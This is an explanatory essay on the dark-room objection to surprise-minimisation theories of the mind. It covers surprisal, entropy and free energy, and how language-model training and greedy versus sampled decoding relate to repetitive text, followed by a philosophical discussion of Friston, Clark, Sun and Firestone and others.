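# The dark-room problem and repetition loops in language models

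## Surprise, text generation and valence: the basic concepts

The dark-room problem is an objection to theories on which minds work to minimise surprise. According to the objection, a creature with no other aim should find an empty, dark room where nothing unexpected happens and stay there, but people and animals do not live like that. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar puzzle. Developers train them to predict text, and a model that always writes the most probable next word can end up repeating one sentence endlessly. Whether the two puzzles are related depends on what "surprise" means in each, and in both the word has a technical sense that differs from its everyday meaning.

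### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit (−log₂ 0.5 = 1), one with probability 0.1 has 3.32 bits, and one with probability 0.97 has 0.04 bits. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so their surprisals add. Three events in a row with these probabilities have a joint probability of 0.0485 and a surprisal of 4.37 bits.

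*Novelty or Surprise?*, which compares several formal notions of surprise, credits the word "surprisal" to the engineer Myron Tribus and points out that the quantity always presupposes some context or model. Many writers shorten the word to "surprise", which invites confusion. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) defines the quantity and cautions that a high value does not mean that anyone consciously experiences surprise. For example, any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a surprisal of about 226 bits, yet a typical order surprises no one who sees it. This report calls the conscious reaction "felt surprise" to distinguish it from surprisal.

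Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 97% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.04 bits and tails 5.06 bits, so the entropy is 0.19 bits. A dark, silent room also has low entropy, because what happens in it is almost entirely predictable.

Suppose somebody tosses the 97% coin while believing it to be fair. Every toss then has a surprisal of 1 bit for them, although the coin's entropy is still 0.19 bits. The average surprisal of a source under a possibly mistaken model is the cross-entropy, and *A Measure of Information Available for Inference* gives the general rule that it never falls below the entropy of the source. The gap, here 0.81 bits, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. One can therefore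 lower one's average surprisal either by learning that the coin is biased or by swapping it for a more predictable one.

### Generative models, prediction error and free energy

An agent's surprisal is measured against a set of expectations called its generative model. Da Costa and colleagues define this model as a joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. In their example, the warmth on an agent's skin is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. Prediction error is the difference between the model's prediction and the actual observation. If the model predicted 20 degrees and the reading is 23, the error is 3 degrees. When the model assigns readings a bell-curve distribution centered on its prediction, surprisal rises with the square of the error, so authors in this field often switch between the two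 terms without comment.

Surprisal is hard for an agent to compute because, as *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* explains, the calculation has to cover every state of the environment that could have produced the sensation. An agent can instead minimize free energy, a computable quantity that is never lower than surprisal. Reducing free energy therefore limits how high surprisal can be.

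In an invented example, someone enters a cabin and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the stove being lit. A lit stove makes the room warm with probability 0.9, and an unlit one with probability 0.1. The overall probability is therefore 0.74 for a warm room and 0.26 for a cold one. The room turns out to be cold, an outcome with a surprisal of 1.94 bits.

To compute free energy, we divide the visitor's guessed probability for each possible state of the stove by the joint probability of that state and the cold room, take the logarithm, and average the results using the guessed probabilities as weights. The old guess, a 0.8 probability that the stove is lit, gives a free energy of 2.69 bits. If the visitor revises the guess by Bayes' rule, that probability drops to 0.31 and free energy drops to 1.94 bits, which is exactly the surprisal. Free energy equals surprisal plus the divergence between the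 guess and the correct Bayesian answer. Since a divergence cannot be negative, free energy cannot go below surprisal.

The visitor can still reduce the remaining 1.94 bits of surprisal by lighting the stove, because a warm room has a surprisal of only 0.43 bits under the same model.

Predictive processing applies this picture to the mind. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. On this view, perception means revising the guess, as the visitor did on feeling the cold, and action means changing the input until it fits the prediction, as with the stove. The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, makes a broader claim about living things: an organism survives only while it stays within a narrow range of states, so its behaviour can be described as minimising free energy. *Waking and dreaming consciousness*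 explains that entropy is the average of surprise over time, so an organism that keeps its surprise low also resists the drift towards disorder that the second law of thermodynamics describes. Da Costa and colleagues take the principle to follow from basic assumptions about systems that persist, but treat their account of how neurons might carry it out as a hypothesis that experiments could count against.

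### How developers train a language model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution over the next token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against saying that a model predicts the "next best word", since choosing a word is a separate step with its own rules.

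Language models are trained on a very large body of text, most of it written by humans. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the procedure. At each position in the text, the program takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This value is the token's surprisal, and its average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of them, to reduce the loss slightly. The process then repeats on new text.

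Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards the spread of human usage, including its uncertainty, so a model with a low loss can still be uncertain about the next word. Suppose that, in the training text, the words "The tea is" continue with "hot" half of the time, with "cold" 30% of the time and with "ready" 20% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average surprisal of 1.49 bits at this point, which is the entropy of the three-way choice and the lowest average any model can reach without further context. A model that gives "hot" a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest evenly has very low surprisal when "hot" comes up but high surprisal the other half of the time, and it averages 3.34 bits.

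Training also uses the correct human text as context for each prediction, whichever tokens the model favoured at earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. When the model later generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one, so an odd or repetitive passage affects the text that follows.

This stage, pretraining, is the first of three that Jurafsky and Martin describe. In the second, developers continue training with the same loss on examples of instructions and good responses. In the third, they use reinforcement learning or a related method to favour responses that people preferred, and the aim is no longer to match the statistics of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the well-calibrated probabilities of pretrained models to the cross-entropy objective, and notes that models may become less well calibrated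 after later training.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and temperature

Generating text requires a rule for choosing one token from the model's distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it continues "The tea is" with "hot" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so it writes "hot" in about 50% of runs, "cold" in 30% and "ready" in 20%. The greedy choice has a surprisal of 1 bit, whereas the sampled choices average 1.49 bits, the entropy of the distribution.

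Temperature sets how random the draw is. The program divides the scores by a number T before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 make the most likely token even more likely, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. The results for the tea example are as follows.

| Rule | "hot" | "cold" | "ready" | Entropy in bits |
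|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.23 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.56 |

As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Aboulalaâ uses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to show why the most probable text is not the most human-looking. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. Sequences with some tails are individually less probable, but there are so many more of them that nearly every real sequence contains some. The all-heads sequence also has an average surprisal of 0.15 bits per toss, well below the coin's entropy of 0.47 bits. Text behaves in much the same way, so a passage made only of the most likely words is similarly untypical.

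In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how predictable GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, found its own text. They had the model continue the openings of web documents under a range of decoding rules, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They then used the same model to compute the perplexity of the text, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, or about 3.6 bits per token, while greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, or about 0.6 bits. The greedy text was far more predictable to the model than the human text, and much of it was repetition.

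Plain sampling produced text with a perplexity of 22.73, or about 4.5 bits per token, well above the human figure. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together have a noticeable share of the probability. Aboulalaâ gives a typical case in which the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens is then almost certain to include at least one implausible token, and the model has to continue from it. The usual remedy is to cut off the tail before sampling. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the perplexity was 13.13, close to the human figure.

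Earlier work found that as generated text grows longer, entropy per step rises and quality falls. Scale alone does not seem to remove this drift. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares a model's entropy over its own generated text with its loss on human text, which would be equal if the model were perfectly calibrated. In tests of models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones accumulated calibration error at a similar rate to the smaller ones.

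For a language model, "low surprisal" can describe text that people wrote or text that the model generated. Training lowers the model's surprisal on human-written text. Greedy decoding produces new text that has low surprisal for the model, but the pretraining loss doesn't reward this, and the user or developer chooses the decoding rule after training.

### Valence

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state. Toothache has negative valence, and the relief when it stops has positive valence. Psychologists distinguish valence from arousal, which is the degree of activation. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence.

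Valence matters here because, on most accounts of welfare, pleasure and suffering are at least part of what makes a life go well or badly for the one living it. Hedonists think nothing else matters to welfare. Others add satisfied desires, or goods such as knowledge and friendship, and on those views a being without valence might still fare well or badly in some respects. But a system with no pleasant or unpleasant states cannot find an empty room or an endlessly repeated sentence unpleasant. Surprisal does not settle whether a system has such states, since anyone can compute the surprisal of rain tomorrow under a weather forecast, and few people would say the forecasting program has moods.

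Some theories nevertheless link valence to prediction error in creatures that have valence. In some of these theories, a state feels good because error is low, and in others because error is falling.

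## A person in a dark room

A dark, silent room has an entropy close to zero, yet people do not stay in one. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). All three see some truth in the idea that living things minimise surprise, but they disagree about how much it explains, and they do not resolve the disagreement.

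### The argument and Thornton's dilemma

The objection amounts to a short argument:

1. Everything an agent does serves to minimise its surprise.
2. Surprise is lowest in a place where nothing changes, such as a dark and silent room.
3. An agent that can reach such a room should therefore go in and stay there.
4. People and animals do not do this. They play, explore and look for new things.
5. So it is false that everything an agent does serves to minimise its surprise.

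Nobody disputes step 4, so a defender of the theory must either reject step 2 or weaken step 1 by admitting that something besides surprise drives action. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, adds that an animal that followed step 3 would find neither food nor a mate, so its kind would die out. People also tend to find such rooms unpleasant, but the argument does not depend on that.

In the dialogue, Thornton objects that nobody can calculate surprise without first deciding how to assign probabilities. He imagines going to a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch, which is improbable to someone expecting football. If he decides that he is at an athletics meeting, the scene becomes ordinary and his surprise falls. But it falls only because he arrived expecting football. Thornton argues that a theory of surprise reduction assumes an interpretation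 like this, and that it becomes circular when its defenders also use it to explain where the interpretation came from.

One way to avoid the circle is to suppose that the agent receives only raw sensory data and does not interpret it. The probability of a sensation is then how often it occurs, and average surprisal is the entropy of the sensory stream. To lower this entropy, the agent should block its senses, or go to the least stimulating place within reach and stay there. This version of the theory gives a definite but false prediction about behaviour.

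If the agent can instead have any interpretation, no behaviour counts against the theory. Whether a person leaves the room or stays, we can say they had a model on which doing so was probable. This removes the dark-room problem, but Thornton objects that the hypothesis now seems true by definition. He asks Friston whether surprise reduction explains adaptive behaviour by itself or only together with other principles.

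### The same room under two models

Friston answers that no other principle is necessary, and he rejects step 2. The surprisal of a sensation depends both on the sensation and on the model that gives it a probability. H(s) is the entropy of the sensory signals *s* by themselves and measures only how much they vary. H(s|m) is their average surprise for an agent with the model *m*. A dark room minimises H(s), but the free-energy principle concerns H(s|m). Whether the room keeps H(s|m) low depends on what the model predicts. An agent whose model predicts rich and changing surroundings will find the room surprising and leave as soon as it can.

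An invented example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose that every minute is either dark or light. In a certain room 99% of minutes are dark, and in the street outside only 10% are. A cave beetle's model gives a dark minute a probability of 0.99. A person's model, for waking hours, gives it a probability of 0.1. A dark minute then has a surprisal of 0.01 bits for the beetle and 3.32 bits for the person, and a light minute has 6.64 bits for the beetle and 0.15 for the person. Weighting these values by how often dark and light minutes occur gives the averages. (Where model and place do not match, the average is the cross-entropy of the previous section.)

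| Place | Entropy of the signals, H(s) | Average surprisal for the beetle | Average surprisal for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 3.29 bits |
| Street | 0.47 bits | 5.98 bits | 0.47 bits |

The room has the lower H(s) whoever is in it. But walking out cuts the person's average surprisal from 3.29 bits to 0.47, while it would raise the beetle's from 0.08 bits to 5.98, so step 2 of the argument is true of the beetle and false of the person.

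Friston and colleagues point out that creatures like the beetle exist. They are called troglophiles, animals that evolved to cope with caves. Friston compares everyone else in a dark room to a spectator who arrives at a football ground and finds it empty. Very little is happening there, but the spectator is surprised until they find an explanation, such as having come a day early.

Friston uses the word "model" to cover not just opinions but also assumptions implicit in the body, for example in the wavelengths of light that receptors in the eye respond to and in the strengths of the connections between neurons. He cites a theorem by the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In this sense, an animal that copes with life in a forest is a model of the forest. Clark accepts this broad use of the word and agrees that the dark room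 does not attract creatures like us.

### Revising the expectation instead of leaving

The spectator at the empty ground can stop being surprised without leaving, by finding a new explanation. The person in the dark room seems able to do the same. After some hours they could raise their probability for a dark minute from 0.1 to 0.99. Their average surprisal in the room would then fall to 0.08 bits, less than the 0.47 bits available in the street. If every expectation changes with the evidence, staying again minimises surprise better than leaving.

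Fink and Zednik (2017), in *Meeting in the Dark Room*, raise a difficulty for theories in which the brain makes predictions at several levels, from the next sensation up to general expectations about one's life. The same theory can explain both why a person leaves a dark room and why they stay. Suppose a person's higher levels predict change, movement and exploration. Sitting in the dark increases the error at those levels but reduces it at the lower levels, which correctly predict more darkness. The person could leave, or they could stay and lower the precision of the higher predictions, meaning the confidence placed in them.

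One reply to the dark-room problem is that a person who stays in the room will eventually want to eat. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that hunger, thirst and loneliness are surprising because people do not expect to be in these states in the long run. It adds that relatives and landlords will eventually visit too. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, disputes the part about hunger, because a person lying in the dark can predict its course very well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote this passage and stress that everyone agrees a hungry person would leave. The theory has to show that minimising prediction error would make them leave.

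Defenders can answer with accounts, described by Sims, on which the brain predicts healthy values for the body's internal readings, such as temperature and glucose levels. A starving person may correctly forecast that their glucose will fall and still have a growing prediction error, because the level is moving further from the healthy value. This seems to meet Klein's objection, but only if the brain keeps predicting the healthy value. If it lowered its prediction as glucose fell, the error would vanish and the person would starve without any surprise.

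Fink and Zednik therefore look for predictions that an agent cannot revise, and they find them in the body. An animal can't change its anatomy or its fit to its habitat as quickly as it changes a belief. They admit that this blurs the boundary between the model and the world it is supposed to predict, since the animal's body and habitat are now part of the model.

Fixed predictions raise another problem. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) reports a later argument by Klein about the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If the prediction drives drinking, it must resist evidence. Otherwise, a long thirst would count against it, and the thirsty person could simply stop expecting to drink. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated ought to give up this prediction. Adding exceptions does not help much, since nearly every situation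 would need one. Sun and Firestone mention religious fasts and hunger strikes, and suspect that a prediction with enough exceptions only describes, after the fact, how people act. On the traditional view, which explains action by a belief together with a desire, the person simply keeps their other beliefs and stops wanting that water. *Controlled Optimism*, a reply to Sun and Firestone by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, appeals to optimistic bodily predictions with innately high precision.

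### Thornton's camera robots

If some expectations have to stay fixed, it matters a great deal which ones. Thornton illustrates this with four imaginary robots, MIN1 to MIN4, built to film a football match from good angles. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels then appears in the top-right corner of the picture.

- MIN1 bases the probability of a pixel's colour on how light falls on solid objects. Pink is possible but unlikely in a stadium, so surprise is moderate. The robot moves about to get a sharper edge on the blob, and crashes into a barrier.
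- MIN2 uses the statistics of the image itself, under which a picture made up of blobs is the least surprising kind. It does nothing.
- MIN3 uses only the texture of neighbouring pixels. A patch of plain pink is very improbable under this model, so the robot wanders through the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The flag's near-chequerboard pattern is the least surprising thing it can look at.
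- MIN4 uses roughly the probabilities that a human would, based on such things as the rules of football, social norms and the way solid objects move. It identifies the blob as a pink elephant standing on the pitch, registers extremely high surprise and flees.

In the four cases, the same instruction to minimise surprise produces a crash, no action, a search for tartan and flight. MIN3 has in effect found its own dark room. Thornton concludes that there is no limit to the strategies that could count as reducing surprise until somebody settles how to determine the probabilities.

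Clark thinks that selection narrows the choice of probability models. If only robots that act in certain ways survive and reproduce, the survivors will have models that suit their surroundings. Friston goes further and holds that for a given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. He considers this selection a form of free-energy minimisation that operates on models instead of beliefs or actions.

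Clark doesn't see how the principle settles the matter, because someone first has to choose the task for comparing the robots and the period to average over. Friston replies that the task is to keep free energy low over time, "nothing more, and nothing less". Clark then asks which of the many animals in a wood would be optimal. Friston answers that one could in principle rank them by the entropy of their sensory states over time, and that animals which keep this entropy low only briefly would have higher average surprise and lower fitness.

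The robots suggest that Clark's worry is justified. A designer who compared them by surprise alone would have little reason to reject MIN2, which registers very little surprise, while a designer who wanted good footage would reject it because of the footage. The beetle and the person raise the same problem. The beetle in its cave averages 0.08 bits of surprisal and the person in the street 0.47, so if lower surprisal alone made for a better model, selection ought to favour life in caves. Friston can reply that he compares models within one environment, and that a creature has to last. But then creatures are selected for survival, and the survivors' low surprisal is a consequence. He would not accept this contrast between survival and low surprisal, because he regards fitness and low free energy as closely related, and notes that some consider them the same thing. The charge of triviality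 is about whether equating them explains anything.

### Self-prediction and self-reinforcement

Friston stated the model-relative reply briefly in 2013, when he wrote that a dark room is surprising because "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". Sun and Firestone grant that this solves the problem as stated, since a person who predicts that they will not linger in the room can make the prediction true by leaving. But they object that the same kind of reply would explain any behaviour, and they compare it with an episode from the history of psychology.

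The behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain human behaviour, including speech, by reinforcement, in which rewards make an action more likely. In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without evident reward, such as talking to themselves when alone, playing music in private and imitating the sounds of cars and aeroplanes. Skinner's explanation was that people reinforce themselves, because they find these activities rewarding. Chomsky replied that this is false if it means that each activity really is rewarding, and trivial if "rewarding" applies to whatever a person does.

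Sun and Firestone argue that the self-prediction explanation is likewise either false or trivially true. It may be false, since they doubt that people really predict how long they will linger in rooms. Otherwise it is trivial, because any behavior could be explained the same way. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

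The charge of falsehood has less force against Friston than it would against someone who claimed that people think about dark rooms, because his prior beliefs include features of the eye, which influence behaviour without anyone having to think about them. But the more broadly prediction is defined, the easier it is to find one for any behaviour. Independent evidence would help here, and Fink and Zednik cite the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's warning against assuming priors merely to fit the behaviour in question. For instance, a researcher who infers from someone's leaving the room that they expected light should be able to detect that expectation in another task, such as judging whether a faint flash occurred.

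### Three problems under one name

Sims argues that critics use the dark room to express three separate worries. One is the negative problem, the worry in steps 1 to 5 that surprise minimisers should avoid stimulation altogether. The model-relative reply answers this worry, provided some expectations stay fixed.

The positive problem is that creatures value some states that their past makes improbable. Sims takes three examples from Gershman and Daw. The first amphibian on land was in an unusual place, but it did not have to go back into the water. A wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer will eat more than it is used to, and a person who has been poor all their life will accept a winning lottery ticket. Sims answers that some expectations are deeper than others. Wealth may be improbable for the poor person, but they have a deeper expectation of being fed and having resources, which the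 ticket helps to meet. Exploration is also part of the positive problem, and free-energy theorists have a separate reply to that part.

That answer leads to the triviality problem. Sims thinks the deep expectations that differ between species must be innate, because the regularities of a shared environment are the same for every species in it. To explain where these expectations come from, he uses the broadest form of the free-energy principle, in which natural selection is also a kind of prediction-error minimisation. The theory then covers so much that it may no longer be testable.

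Friston accepts part of this. He says in the dialogue that the tautology "is deliberate" and compares it with natural selection, where creatures are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here. He also claims that the principle adds something to the truism that agents often occupy the states they frequent. He argues that agents must perform some kind of perceptual inference because they work with free energy and not with surprise itself. Thornton answers that no way of bounding surprise can determine whether reducing it makes a creature live longer.

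Sims points out that natural selection also looks true by definition, though biologists treat it as a theory about causes. The comparison helps only up to a point, because "the fittest survive" explains nothing about a population of finches until somebody has measured beaks and seeds, and the free-energy principle also needs hypotheses about particular animals. Klein, whom Sims quotes, objects that tautologies may give reasons to believe something but "don't explain why things happen". He regards the principle as an idealisation like the frictionless plane, perhaps useful but literally false. Sims is willing to accept this, since something similar may be true of the laws of physics.

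People who build models with the theory have made related concessions. In a thesis on the free-energy principle, Tschantz writes that it has moved from empirical hypotheses into "unfalsifiable territory", and asks how it can still inform empirical science. One of his answers is that it can help to design artificial agents. If the principle is a mathematical framework, anything testable has to come from the specific models that people build with it. Klein, in a short unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing* (2020), demands mechanisms, because even a very precise mathematical description of behaviour does not show how a brain produces it under tight limits of space, speed and energy.

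### A legacy of cognitivism?

The person in the dark room faces a problem only if their model has to describe the room correctly. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) studies the paradox with a simulated agent and traces it mainly to this requirement. Baltieri and Buckley see the requirement as a remnant of cognitivism, and in particular of the belief that agents should encode accurate world models. Cognitivism explains thinking as computation over internal representations of the world.

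Baltieri and Buckley describe the alternative in their 2019 commentary, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*. In their account, a generative model captures the relations between sensing and moving that matter for behaviour. It generates expectations of desired states, which the agent then brings about by acting. Such a model can be crude, and they cite simulated agents that behave adaptively with simple linear models or with direct links between sensing and moving. On this view, a person can keep expecting light after an hour in the dark, because the expectation describes a desired state and is not a forecast about the room.

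This is a good answer to the revision problem, though it makes the theory less ambitious. Prediction-based theories were attractive partly because they seemed to do without desires, and a model with desired states looks much like a model with desires. Baltieri and Buckley insist that the mathematics stays the same and that the change is more than a matter of words. Junker and colleagues nevertheless see a choice between parsimony and completeness. A theorist can keep predictions as the only kind of mental state and leave parts of motivation unexplained, or can admit states that work like desires and explain more.

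The model-relative reply therefore defeats the argument in steps 1 to 5, since low entropy in a room does not imply low surprise for the person in it. But it does not show that surprise minimisation alone explains why people leave, because the explanation also depends on which of their expectations resist evidence. In humans, the best candidates are expectations about quantities the body must keep within narrow limits, such as temperature and blood glucose. Researchers can measure these quantities without first seeing whether the person leaves, so an explanation that relies on them can at least be tested.

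## A dark room with food and warmth

An expectation about the body can make a person leave a dark room only if the person holds it despite contrary evidence. Van de Cruys and colleagues call such expectations optimistic predictions. The person predicts a favourable state, such as an adequate glucose level, and then acts to bring it about. Critics can respond by imagining a dark room that supplies food and warmth, so that the body's predictions come true without any effort from the person.

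### Acting or updating

Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that when a prediction fails, its precision determines whether an agent acts to make it true or revises it. In a famine, the body holds its glucose prediction so firmly that low readings do not revise it, and the persistent error keeps the person looking for food. A child who sees herself as a "math whiz" holds her prediction less firmly. It works as a goal at first, but when she discovers that she isn't that good at mathematics, she revises it, and it becomes an ordinary belief about her ability. On this account, a goal differs from a belief only in how strongly it resists evidence, and one can become the other.

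As an invented example, suppose the body predicts a glucose level of 90 milligrams per decilitre and every reading is 60. For bell-curve distributions, Bayes' rule moves the prediction to the average of the old prediction and the readings, each weighted by its precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a precise prediction has a narrow spread.

| Precision of the prediction | Prediction after one reading | Prediction after nine readings |
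|---|---|---|
| Equal to that of one reading | 75 | 63 |
| 1,000 times that of one reading | 89.97 | 89.7 |

In the top row, the tenth reading is only 3 units off, so action has little error left to remove. In the bottom row, it is still almost 30 units off, and only eating will remove that error.

Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise*, had earlier asked whether people halfway through a famine are really surprised, even in the technical sense, to find no food. He answered that talk of expecting to find food is shorthand for a set of linked predictions, including those about the body's internal state, and their precisions.

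The account also needs to explain where precision comes from. Otherwise a theorist could assign it to whichever prediction fits the behaviour. According to Van de Cruys and colleagues, some bodily predictions are innately precise, and other predictions can gain precision when a person repeats an action, as with habits, or adopts the expectations of parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a political conviction temporarily has more precision than the body's predictions about food. Precision also depends on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the predicted state, which is why the child gives up her prediction.

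Their evidence that confident predictions can change the body comes from placebo treatments. People who expect pain relief often get some, the effect reaches the spinal cord, and its size varies when experimenters manipulate how confident the subjects are. This supports the link between precision and bodily effects, but it is weaker support for the claim that precision makes people leave a room, because placebo pain relief doesn't require the patient to move.

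Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that precision is zero-sum. More weight on a prediction means less weight on the evidence, so a prediction weighted heavily enough to work as a desire cannot also keep the agent informed. In the bottom row of the table, the body's estimate of its own glucose would be off by almost 30 units. The same problem arises in movement. On the predictive account, the brain moves the hand to a mug by predicting that the hand is already there and discounting signals that it isn't. But people correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway, and to do that they need to know where the hand is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they deny that every level could do without the distinction.

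### The Homeostatic Room

Sun and Firestone answer these replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) by adding to the room a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat, and whatever else the body requires. They call the result the Homeostatic Room. If the states an agent expects are the ones that keep its body in balance, this room should be ideal. The body predicts a glucose level of 90 and gets 90, and nothing else in the room changes. Sun and Firestone think you would be unlikely to stay. They offer this as an intuition and report no experiment, but for a stay of months it is hard to disagree with them.

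A defender can first ask whether the room meets every need. Clark lists exercise and company, along with food and water, among the basic needs that keep people close to their set points. By that list, the person in the room still has errors to remove. But a designer could add a treadmill and a companion, and most people would presumably still want to leave eventually.

A surprise minimiser might leave even the Homeostatic Room if it predicts particular things outside. Sun and Firestone consider this possibility, in which people are optimistic about which friends they will see and which hikes they will take. Habit gives it some support. Someone who has walked in the hills every Sunday for ten years should have a precise prediction of doing so again, and a researcher could count the past walks without first watching whether the person leaves the room.

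But a person can also repeat staying in the room. If repetition builds precision, then after enough Sundays indoors the prediction of staying should overtake the prediction of walking. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learn what they prefer by counting what they encounter. Agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, notices that spaghetti has come up slightly more often than other dishes, orders more of it, and ends up eating spaghetti for life. An agent of this type in the Homeostatic Room would learn to prefer the room.

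Habit also cannot explain why people want to do things for the first time. Sun and Firestone mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-postponed trip, with little time left in which better predictions could be useful. A defender has to rely on expectations learned from other people, such as a friend who described the place. That is possible, but it is no longer clear how to measure the precision of the expectation except by whether the patient goes.

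In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues accept the optimism reply and add an explanation of curiosity. They argue that an agent which minimises surprise over a long period must reduce its uncertainty about the world, and so will leave a dull place to gather information. The argument seems strongest for a creature whose surroundings may change. Someone who doubts that the drip will keep running has good reason to find out how it works and what lies outside. If the supply is reliable for life, better predictions would not make the body's future any safer, and the person's curiosity would have to matter for its own sake. Seth and colleagues build this into their models through a quantity called expected free energy, under which a plan rates better the more information it is expected to yield. They concede that the approach may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters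 or read poetry.

A liking for moderate novelty may appear early in life. Clark cites experiments by Kidd and colleagues in which seven- and eight-month-old babies watched sequences of events and were most likely to look away when the events were very predictable or very unpredictable. He suggests that part of this tendency may be innate. In the thesis *Seeking Uncertainty*, White thinks curiosity may be as central to animal life as the need for food and shelter. If so, the Homeostatic Room lacks something people need, and the theory can account for a person's reason to leave it in the same way it accounts for hunger.

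But a room could also satisfy curiosity. Clark describes a darkened room that contains only a computer monitor with an endless supply of puzzles, each hard enough to allow steady improvement before the next one appears. A mind that sought only steady improvement in its predictions would stay there. In his second example, a mind that seeks to predict as much as possible could spend its life arranging coloured tiles into larger and larger patterns. Clark concludes that for any goal stated purely in terms of information, somebody could design a room that trivially satisfies it.

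Clark's solution is that people do not live in such rooms. They grow up among books, music, sports and sciences, and by inventing more of these they keep changing what there is to predict. A pianist learns to reduce error on difficult melodies because a musical tradition values them. An adult placed in the Homeostatic Room would therefore already have projects that they could not pursue there. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, but it requires giving up the idea that minimising surprise alone accounts for these motives. Clark acknowledges this when he attributes them mostly to social and intellectual history. The explanation also suggests that someone raised from birth in the room with the monitor might have little reason to leave it.

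### Whether optimism presupposes desire

Sun and Firestone see a deeper problem in the examples of friends and hikes. Being optimistic means, roughly, predicting that what one wants will happen. Predicting a feast is optimistic for someone who likes feasts, but an optimistic ascetic would predict a day of solitary meditation. A theorist therefore has to know what people desire in order to say which of their predictions are optimistic. Evolved drives cannot settle the question, because the ascetic does not live by them. Sun and Firestone say that the theory, which was supposed to replace desires with predictions, ends up relying on the same desires that everyone already knew people had.

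One reply is to drop the word "optimistic". The mechanism only needs predictions that resist evidence and lead to action, whether or not anybody calls the predicted state favourable. The ascetic's prediction of meditation could have gained its precision from teachers and years of practice. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that the traditional explanation, that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, leaves the origin of goals unexplained. Their own theory at least offers a way for agents to acquire and lose goals. This answers the charge of circular definition, though the account of how people's predictions gain precision is only a sketch.

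In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, Clark left open whether motives are disguised predictions or whether the theory also needs value and desire. *Beyond desire* (2020) defends the view that motives are predictions. As Junker and colleagues summarise Clark's view, a desire is a counterfactual prediction, a prediction of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way, and how strongly it moves a person depends on its precision relative to other predictions. For the person in the Homeostatic Room, wanting to see a friend would be a precise prediction of the friend's company, which walking out would make true. Clark's *Extending the Predictive Mind* (2022) applies the idea to planning, where the brain chooses among actions by predicting the futures they would lead to.

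This raises the question of what adjusts the precisions. Junker and colleagues argue that if people can raise the precision of a prediction whenever it suits them, the theory still relies on desire under another name. If an automatic mechanism does it, defenders must explain that mechanism using only Bayesian updating.

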